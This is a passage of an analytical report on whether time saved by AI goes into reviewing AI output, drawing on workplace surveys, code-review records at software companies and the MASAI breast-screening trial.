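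The studies don't record time spent on review either. The American diaries count it simply as work, and survey respondents report only the total time AI saved. Careful checking reduces that total, as it did for the slower of Lijo's two analysts. Suh and Oh's model includes verification as one of the "process frictions" that reduce the benefit of AI.

The closest evidence comes from Bick and colleagues, who asked about checking tasks. Among people whose job includes checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance, only 7.9% used AI to do it, compared with the 27.6% that the task's exposure score predicted. Around half of those who develop business plans or evaluate whether projects are feasible used AI for those tasks. These figures don't measure time spent, and most of the checking is of ordinary paperwork. But they suggest that by early 2026 AI was helping many more people to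 produce documents than to check them. If so, the number of documents could easily grow faster than people's capacity to read them.

The savings that people report would close only a small part of such a gap. Suppose a reviewer who spends eight hours a week on review saves 2.2 hours on other work, the average for American users in 2024, and uses all of it for reviewing. Review time rises by 27.5%, so if AI increases the number of items by more than that, each one still gets less time than before. Reviewers who save a full day a week could review twice as many items without spending less time on each, but only if their employer gives them no other work for that day.

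## Why does saved time turn into more work?

Workers sometimes take on the extra work themselves. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They found that people with access to AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

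The study was an ethnography, so the researchers watched people work and talked to them instead of running an experiment. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the company two days a week and interviewed about forty people from engineering, design and other departments. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the business school, that the researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI increases work and noticed the pattern only as they spent time with employees.

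People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They also worked during their breaks, sending a prompt over lunch, before a meeting or in the evening when an idea came to them. Many worked on several things at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the effect and called the productivity boost from AI exhausting.

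Multitasking is a particular problem for oversight. An engineer who reviews a colleague's code while two AI agents wait for instructions may record an hour of review but give the code much less than an hour's attention. Ye warns that constant switching can impair judgement and increase errors, though interviews are a poor way to measure how many errors people make.

The study covers one technology company and has no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the extra work; the company may have had a busy year for other reasons. Ranganathan and Ye also describe the research as still in progress. Their observations are good evidence of how people come to add work, but not of how many hours the added work takes or how common it is elsewhere.

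Extra work can come from workers' own ambitions, from employers' targets or from competition between companies. The source affects who can protect time for review. Workers can choose to stop adding tasks, but they can't lower a target that a manager has set, and the manager may not be able to lower it either if rival companies are producing more.

### Work that people choose to add

The clearest figure for added work comes from an AI company's study of its own staff. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, software tests and experiments that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work, which implies that roughly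 16% of all their work was extra.

The 27% figure is imprecise because people answering Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, such as 0–20% or 20–40%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, even if everyone answered accurately. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

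For almost every type of task, staff reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the saved time went to more engineering, to reviewing Claude's output or to life outside work. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up code they hadn't written or because they kept working on problems they would once have given up on.

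Anthropic's engineers have merged far more code since then, so the share of extra work may also have changed. The 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 are the same kind of work on a larger scale.

One engineer explained that Claude greatly reduced the energy needed to start on a problem, "and therefore I'm willing to tackle so many additional things." It is hard to separate this kind of willingness from an employer's expectations, especially at a company that sells the tool. Ye describes how ambition can turn into expectation when people take on more work because it is exciting, their colleagues and managers get used to it, and the extra effort becomes the norm.

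### Work that employers expect

Many workers say this has already happened to them. In October 2026, the polling firm Pollfish surveyed 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs for Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software. Of those who used AI, 46% said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, while 5% said expectations had fallen, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*.

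Hubstaff's poll doesn't show that AI raised the expectations. Employers also ask more of people who gain experience, get promoted or lose a colleague. Without the same figure for workers who don't use AI, it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to AI. Hubstaff also didn't weight the answers to match the workforce, and it has a commercial interest in how employers manage time.

When asked what they did with the time they saved, more respondents said they finished work earlier (39%) than said they took on additional tasks (26%), while 15% said little had changed. However, "finished earlier" could mean that they went home sooner or just that they completed an assignment sooner.

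Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, said that AI was giving time back to employees, "but most organizations aren't capturing it as capacity." He suggested that employers might use the results to plan for 2027. An employer who took this advice would turn the freed time into output, so some workers may lose the time they have freed once their employer notices it.

Managers can also press people to use AI. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that bosses now treat AI as an issue in staff appraisals. If appraisals reward visible output, someone who uses the saved time to check work carefully could be rated below a colleague who produces more and checks less. Workers with few other job options are probably least able to resist this pressure, which would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that hours rose more where employers dominated local hiring.

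Colleagues can also create extra work. In the Hubstaff poll, 53% of AI users said they at least once a month received AI-assisted work that needed substantial correction, and 45% spent an hour or more a week reviewing or fixing such work. This time goes to oversight, but some of it only makes up for checks the sender skipped, as Lijo's faster analyst did.

### When competitors have the same tool

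Suppose a company sells ten reports a week for $400 each, and each takes four hours to write. If AI halves the writing time and the price stays the same, the company can still earn $4,000 a week from 20 hours of work, and its staff could spend the other 20 hours on checking. But if rivals use the same AI to cut their price to $200 and the company has to match them, it must sell 20 reports a week to earn as much, and writing those takes all 40 hours. Customers then get the benefit of the saved time through lower prices, and the company can afford longer checks only if some customers will pay for them.

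Competition may plausibly push employers to fill the time that AI frees, but the evidence for this is thin. Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose more where competition was strong, which fits this explanation, but their finding is based on exposure to AI rather than use of it. The evidence that workers add tasks and that expectations rise is much stronger.

### How faster ideas create a backlog of experiments

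Work can also pile up because AI speeds up only one stage of a process, as is well documented in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of how people use Google's AI model Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

The seven-hour average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They made up about three quarters of the sample, so if the rest saved nothing, the average for the whole sample was about five hours. According to 新浪网's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, nearly 30% of the saved time went into producing more research, about 20% into experiments and data collection,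 and another 20% into harder questions.

Much of the new research is waiting to be tested. About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

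新浪网 illustrates the problem with an imaginary laboratory that used to come up with ten promising ideas a month and test eight of them. With AI, it comes up with 100 but can test only ten, so its backlog grows by 90 ideas a month instead of two.

AI can produce hypotheses quickly. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes the case of the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI system, Co-Scientist. Within two days it produced five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. Penadés recognised it because his team had already done the work. A team that hadn't would have had five hypotheses to test and a ranking it might not trust.

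However, an untested hypothesis can sit in a file for years and create almost no work until someone decides to pursue it. A laboratory that tests the best ten of 100 ideas may learn more than one that tests eight out of ten, but it is difficult to tell which ideas are best. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. Codreanu also hopes that AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and value, which would speed up the sorting but not the experiments.

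Some of the scientists' saved time does go to oversight. Codreanu told Hall that among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves the average amount, a quarter is about an hour and three quarters a week. These figures are more direct evidence than the surveys of working hours, but they don't show how carefully scientists check each result, because nobody counted how many results they had to check.

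Chat records also suggest that scientists don't simply accept what AI gives them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The rate of checking could be higher than a third, since scientists may read a paper or rerun a calculation without telling ChatGPT, or lower, since asking for clarification isn't the same as checking.

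Codreanu calls the time spent on checking a "verification tax", and doesn't expect better models to remove it entirely, because science depends on replication and expert judgement. Scientists can reduce it by choosing questions whose answers are easy to check. Most of the scientists said that AI had made research more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged them towards safer, more incremental projects. If the difficulty of checking is part of the reason, a shortage of time for checking affects which questions scientists ask as well as how well they verify the answers.

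### When the extra work is welcome

Added work can also help oversight. Anthropic's staff said that without AI they would have skipped some tasks, including documentation and tests, both of which can make software easier to review. A team that uses saved time to write better tests has less time left to read code, but it may find more problems in each hour of reading.

Many people also seem to enjoy the extra work. Ye found that employees described a sense of momentum while experimenting with AI, but when they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Workers can therefore take on each extra task willingly and still regret how much they took on overall.

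Some of the increase in work may be temporary. Anthropic classed 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to Claude Code as "papercuts", small annoyances that people normally put off fixing. A company that has tolerated a thousand of these for years could fix most of them in a few months and then have fewer left to fix, much as demand for cloth grew more slowly once people had plenty of clothes. Ye expects the increase to continue, with each rise in output raising expectations for the next. Eight months at one company is too short to tell which will happen.

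How much work AI adds may also depend on a person's position. Cawley reports that bosses say AI has shortened their working day, while most ordinary workers say it hasn't shortened theirs. Both could be right, because a senior manager who uses AI to summarise documents can often decide what to do with the time saved, while an employee may already have another task to start. Managers may also save time by passing on AI drafts that their staff then have to check. If managers assume that everyone's day has got shorter, they may set targets that their staff can meet only by spending less time on review.

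### What housework can and can't explain

Several of these patterns resemble what happened with household appliances. People vacuumed their carpets far more often than they had beaten them because vacuuming was easy to start, and the Anthropic engineer gave much the same reason for taking on more problems. Housewives took over laundry that they had once paid others to do. Similarly, an engineer at Anthropic who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface with Claude, which surprised the company's designers.

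When a task moves from one person to another, it can add to the second person's work even as the total shrinks, as with the family that let its laundress go. Some of the wider responsibilities that Ranganathan and Ye observed may be transfers of this kind, so they don't necessarily mean that the company had more work overall.

Housework is a weaker comparison for predicting when demand will level off. A family can wear only so many clean shirts, and the people who want them live with the person who does the washing. A company sells to a whole market, and its customers don't see how tired its staff are. An employer can also raise a quota within weeks of noticing that people finish early.

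The office working day usually ends, which gives employees a protection that housewives lacked, since they could always pick up their work again. The employees who sent prompts over lunch and in the evening were giving up some of that protection, and their work was becoming more like housework.

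## What has happened to code review as AI writes more code?

Code reviewers look for bugs in a proposed change. They also learn how the code works, so that more than one person can repair it later. Code review grew out of formal inspections, which were meetings where people with set roles went through the code together.

Few kinds of work leave better records of checking. Programmers' tools log when each pull request arrived, who commented on it, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it, and many projects make these logs public. There is also a great deal to study. GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

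But careless and careful approvals look alike in these logs, so researchers have to judge how careful reviewers were from comments, approval rates and waiting times, or ask the reviewers.

### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues held interviews and used them to write a survey, which they emailed to 28,130 people at the company in July and August 2026. About 9% responded. Only people who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted coding answered questions about what had changed. Most of these questions went to a random subset of them, so most of the percentages below are based on about 240 to 320 answers each. The remaining respondents saw no change.

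| Compared with the time before AI-assisted writing | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same mistakes in several pull requests | 24% | 32% |
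| Revisions that didn't address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| Descriptions that left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

The answers about thoroughness matter most for oversight. Reviewers who said they fell short of their own standards more often than before outnumbered those who said less often by more than two to one, and 35% said they fell short at least half the time. Interviewees blamed the number and size of the changes, colleagues waiting for approval, and managers who set targets without allowing for review. One said of people who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Over half of respondents also said reviewing drained them more than before, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

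When Newman and colleagues asked how people were coping, 34% said they were allocating more time to review. AI may not have saved them that time, though. If saved time were covering the extra reviewing, other duties shouldn't suffer, but review interfered with them more often for 32% of respondents. It interfered less often for 21%, and the difference could be due to chance.

More encouragingly, most respondents (71%) said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as a change's design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was partly because AI tools can catch small errors, which lets reviewers think about larger ones, and partly because the volume of code leaves no time for details. Reviewers could therefore agree with the survey's statement whether they skip details because a tool has checked them or because they have too much code to review. Some design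 work has also moved into review from an earlier stage, as 44% said that authors now discussed design with them less before submitting code, while 20% disagreed.

Several problems that people feared hadn't become more common. Descriptions of changes had improved, probably because AI writes them readily. Respondents also saw fewer repeated mistakes, although interviewees had complained of more. Newman and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed because the interviewees were senior people with heavy review loads, some of whom worked on old code that AI handles badly. If so, the burden of AI-written code may fall hardest on the people who already reviewed the most.

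All these answers depend on memory, and people frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. But respondents also reported better descriptions and fewer repeated mistakes. People who only wanted to complain would be unlikely to mention those improvements, so the complaints deserve some weight.

### Does AI review help people keep up?

Reviewers use AI too. At this company, 82% of respondents had used it for reviewing, mostly to understand a change or to discuss possible comments. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had worsened it. For speed, the figures were 68% and 11%.

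Yet people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. Newman and colleagues also compared respondents by how often they used AI for review, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on the changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI-assisted writing began.

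This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to use it. Suppose one reviewer gets ten pull requests a week and spends 40 minutes on each without AI, or under seven hours in total. Another gets 30, and AI cuts the time for each from 40 minutes to 25. AI saves the second reviewer seven and a half hours a week, but that person still reviews for twelve and a half hours, so in a survey, the AI user would report more trouble keeping up. The interviewee who realised that reviewing could fill eight hours a day built a review agent for that reason.

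The correlation does count against the stronger claim that AI review has already solved the problem. Almost everyone at the company had access to AI review, but keeping up had still become harder for most people.

Reviewers believe AI has improved their reviews, but in the same part of the survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Reviews may have improved even as human oversight shrank, if reviewers using AI find more problems than they did alone while examining less themselves. The survey can't show whether this happened, because the questions about AI's effects and those about thoroughness went to different respondents.

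### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at another company, a mid-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. These records show what reviewers did without relying on their memory. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

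The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. That left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
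| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't show how the counts changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. On that scale, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

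The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If developers had put much of their saved time into careful reviewing, the number of commented reviews per person should have risen. Something other than time may have limited that number, such as how many changes a person can concentrate on, but there is no sign in these figures that AI gave reviewers more capacity for close reading.

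Some checking may not appear in the logs, since developers can do it before they submit a pull request. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reports in *Balancing AI tensions* that when developers save time writing code, they often spend it auditing the code.

He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected all code. Part of the decline was deliberate, since late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

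This company is probably an extreme case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and it set a public target for merging code. Its managers counted merged pull requests, whether or not anyone had read them.

### Longer waits and more merges without review

Faros AI, which sells software that measures how engineering teams work, has published figures from its customers two years in a row. The 2025 research covered over 10,000 developers. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests, and review time increased by 91%.

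Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which people used AI least with the two in which they used it most. The median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-use quarters, so a review that once took four hours would take nearly 22. The number of pull requests merged without review by either a person or AI was 31.3% higher, so a team that used to merge ten unreviewed changes a month would merge about 13.

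Faros warns that the two datasets differ in size, period and membership, so the figures don't show that the slowdown in review grew from 91% to 441.5% in a year. Merged pull requests per developer also rose much less in the second report, by 16.2%. Faros thinks slow reviews were holding up other pull requests, but the difference in customers could also explain the smaller rise.

Time in review mostly measures how long a change spends at the review stage, including nights, weekends and hours in a queue, so it can grow even while reviewers spend less time reading. If reviewers are already busy, a modest increase in work can make the queue much longer. In the simplest queueing model, reviewers who were busy 80% of the time and then received 16.2% more work would take almost three times as long to return each change, even if they spent the same time on each one as before. Faros also found that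 the wait before a reviewer first looked at a change rose by 156.6%, which fits a growing queue.

As a vendor, Faros benefits when companies worry about what AI is doing to their engineering. It also reports only measures that were significantly correlated with AI use, which favours dramatic results and leaves out anything that stayed the same. The quarters with the highest AI use were presumably also more recent, so layoffs, reorganisations or new products in the meantime could also have affected review. Even so, Faros's customers and the company that He and colleagues studied both merged more code with no review, or no human review.

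### Reviews that leave no record

Counts of unreviewed code can also rise when people move their reviewing elsewhere. Treude and Baltes describe Delta, a tool for writing, reviewing and merging code in conversations with AI agents. Its maker, Zed, turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and 33 people had made 570 changes to it without them by mid-September 2026. A developer using Delta might question the agent about every line of a change and ask for three revisions without leaving any comments on a pull request.

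This causes two errors. If a developer reviews code in such a conversation and then opens a pull request as usual, the request has no comments, and a researcher will count it as unreviewed. If nobody opens a pull request, the change doesn't appear in the data. Treude and Baltes give Faros's 31.3% as an example of a figure that could keep rising even if people reviewed every change.

Moving a few reviews into agent conversations could produce an increase close to the one Faros found. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a month, ten of them without review. If it moves the reviews of three others into agent conversations, the records will show 13 unreviewed changes, although people check as much code as before. But such moves are unlikely to account for most of the rise. Faros finished its analysis in March 2026, and only one of the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes examined, Zed's, reported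 using a replacement for pull requests in practice. Developers may have held informal reviews in ordinary coding tools before then, but nobody knows how many.

Review records can also make human oversight look more common than it is. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that people who take part in reviewing AI-generated pull requests are often steering the agent instead of evaluating its work. A comment such as "now add the tests" looks like a review in the data, but its writer may not have evaluated the code.

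### How much human review does AI-written code get?

Researchers who study public projects on GitHub disagree about whether people review most AI-written code. Duma and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, an analysis of GitHub records suggests the gap has since closed. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Projects seem to have trusted agents at first and later treated their work like anyone else's. Duma and colleagues may have found less review because their data come from an earlier period or include changes that projects never merged.

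The amount of independent review also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The equivalent figure for code written by people was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible. The developer is a person checking an AI system's output, which is oversight in the sense used here. But the team has lost the check by a second person that code review was meant to provide, and a developer who misunderstood the problem when writing the prompt may well misunderstand it again when reading the result.

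Even if people review most AI-written code, they may be reading it less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

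Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have approved many acceptable changes begin to approve by reflex. They rule out some alternatives. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But they acknowledge that they couldn't measure the quality of the code, and the agents received updates during 2025. If the updates improved the code, that would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

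The paper's main evidence for habituation over justified trust is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But that would happen under either explanation, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong usually approves a change and writes little, however carefully they looked. To tell the two apart, someone would have to plant known errors in early and late changes and count how many the reviewers caught.

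This study and the GitHub analysis in *3100 Opinions* conflict less than they seem to, because one measures whether anyone reviewed a change and the other measures what reviewers did. A project could stop merging agents' code unread and still have reviewers who comment less each month.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a sign that people put more effort into reviewing AI-generated code. The study analysed 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 public projects, up to November 2025. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. If conversations about human-written code average two rounds, that is about one extra round in every four conversations.

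The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, or that the code was harder to understand and the agent kept misreading their requests. The figure also covers only code that somebody commented on, so a reviewer who approves nine changes without comment and argues at length about the tenth raises the average. The 11.8% comes from only 6,519 conversations, the 2.3% of the dataset in which a person reviewed AI-generated code.

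Zhong and colleagues also studied AI as the reviewer and found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. At least 85% of the conversations that an agent started ended after its first comment. Automated review of 84% of pull requests, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, may therefore provide much less scrutiny than human review of the same share. However, the agents in Zhong and colleagues' dataset are now more than a year old, and current ones may give better advice.

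Another comparison seems to favour human reviewers even more strongly. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 68.4% of those that only people had commented on and 45.2% of those that only AI had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference partly to noisy AI comments. But maintainers may have ignored changes they didn't want, which would explain both why only a bot commented and why the changes weren't merged.

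### What programmers disagree about

*3100 Opinions* began as an attempt to explain conflicting records like these. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and discussion threads about code review, used a language model to pick out the relevant ones, and had AI label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. To avoid favouring one side, they gave one copy of the model neutral instructions, told another to watch for ways AI might weaken review, and told a third to watch for ways it might strengthen it. They then mapped the claims by hand into 67 cause-and-effect relationships, using the model to help find evidence.

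They found enough disagreement to mark three of these relationships as contested. Their central conclusion is that AI can help or harm software quality, depending on the expertise on a team and how the team organises its reviews.

Faros's findings conflict with the practitioners' accounts. It reports that teams with strong engineering practices before AI saw the same deterioration as other teams. Neither source is conclusive. The practitioners' accounts over-represent early adopters and people with something to sell, and a language model may have written some of them. Faros judged teams by their performance before AI, and a team that reviewed 20 changes a week well may have no plan for reviewing 60.

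*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that most of the effort of reviewing AI-written code depends on what its author does before the review. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it worked and a person who would answer questions and maintain it afterwards. They didn't reject code just because AI had written it. If any of these things is missing, the reviewer has to make up for it, which takes extra work that the author avoided.

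*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports on 239 practitioners, probably the same ones. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they described much the same range of checks for both. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that reviewers used to go more lightly over the work of colleagues who reliably wrote good code, but that when they can't tell how much of a change its author has read, they have to treat every change as if an intern had written it. For these reviewers, AI has increased both the number of changes and the time each one takes to review.

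### Has thinner review let more bugs through?

One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed a problem in an email product but broke the way most people viewed their mail. The team noticed the breakage only after merging the change. Reviewers also missed bugs before AI, so such stories can't show that they now miss more.

Rahman and colleagues cite research from before AI which found that released software tended to be better when people had reviewed more of the code and when more people took part in the review. But that research concerned human-written code, and teams that reviewed more may also have been more careful in other ways.

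He and colleagues looked for damage at the company where human review had declined, and found little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one, which should have risen if reviewers were letting more bad code through, fell slightly. Developers who submitted an AI-written change were also no more likely to submit a bug fix within the next two weeks than a new feature.

These tests are crude because developers undo a change only when they notice a serious problem soon after merging it, and a security flaw or a confusing design might not show up for years. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer also rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI had created new bugs or let people fix old ones they had never had time for. Their results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but not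 a slow decline.

Faros's customers seem to have fared worse. As teams went from low to high AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%. But pull requests also grew by 51.3% on average, which suggests that bugs per line of changed code fell by about 15%. This is a rough calculation from averages, and Faros says it has yet to study how far the size of changes explains the bugs. If it is right, the software's users met more bugs because there was more new code.

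Faros's most alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request (failures in live systems relative to the amount of code merged), is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. Both could be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half, but Faros reports that merges per developer rose. The two figures may come from different sets of companies, or a few teams with very few pull requests may have distorted the average. The 57.9% figure is safer to rely on, and it would still be a serious increase for anyone who depends on the systems.

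None of this shows that thin review caused the bugs. A team that produces twice as much code would probably have more bugs even if it reviewed every line as carefully as before. Faros itself blames the quality of the code that reaches reviewers and advises against simply adding more reviewers. A better test would compare changes that a person had read closely with similar changes at the same company that nobody had read. The reviewers couldn't choose which changes to read, because they would pick the riskiest ones, and careful review would then appear to be linked to more bugs.

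## What has happened to review in medicine, science and insurance?

Researchers in breast screening have come close to running the experiment that code review lacks. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography, they randomly chose whose X-rays would get less human reading, then counted the cancers that screening had missed. Scientists also review many papers, and doctors many insurance claims, but hardly anyone counts their mistakes.

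### Breast screening

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University says that in the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the standard one.

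The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that with AI, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, yet they found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading). If workload is proportional to the number of readings, about 88% of the mammograms had one reader and 12% had two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports how many cancers the screening missed, measured by interval cancers, which are breast cancers found between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard procedure's. The rate was 12% lower,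 with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in missed cancers but doesn't establish a decrease.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This rise overstates how many misses AI prevented. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would have appeared later, if at all, and some might never have harmed anyone. Even so, the benefit is probably genuine, according to the position paper, because most were small, invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms didn't increase.

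With AI, the average mammogram got much less human reading, but no more cancers seem to have been missed than without it. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and second readers were assigned to those the AI scored as highest risk. The researchers also checked for harm partway through, after 80,033 women had been screened. At that point, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women had been detected with AI and 5.1 without, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

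### Where did the radiologists' time go?

MASAI shows that radiologists had fewer mammograms to read, but not what they did with the time saved. According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said that AI could let them focus on other clinical tasks, "which might shorten the waiting times for patients". Testing this hope would take records of radiologists' whole working weeks before and after they started using AI.

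Radiologists have plenty of work waiting. Those in Germany's breast screening programme read hundreds of images a week and are in short supply, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Guidelines now also recommend screening women aged 70 to 74 and women under 50, starting at either 40 or 45.

A rough calculation suggests that screening a wider range of ages could use up almost all of the saving. Suppose a programme screens women aged 50 to 69, with equal numbers at every age, and AI cuts readings by 44%. Extending the programme to ages 45 to 74 increases the number of women by half, which leaves 16% fewer readings than before AI. Extending it to ages 40 to 74 increases the number of women by 75%, which leaves only 2% fewer readings. Radiologists would then be about as busy as before, but many more women would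 be screened.

In some places AI may not free any time. A shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. If a clinic was about to give up its second reading anyway, AI would be doing work that no radiologist was going to do.

Programmes can also use AI to add scrutiny. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method found more cancers than conventional reading, but it saves no readings and adds discussions. A programme has to choose whether to use AI to reduce radiologists' hours or to add a check.

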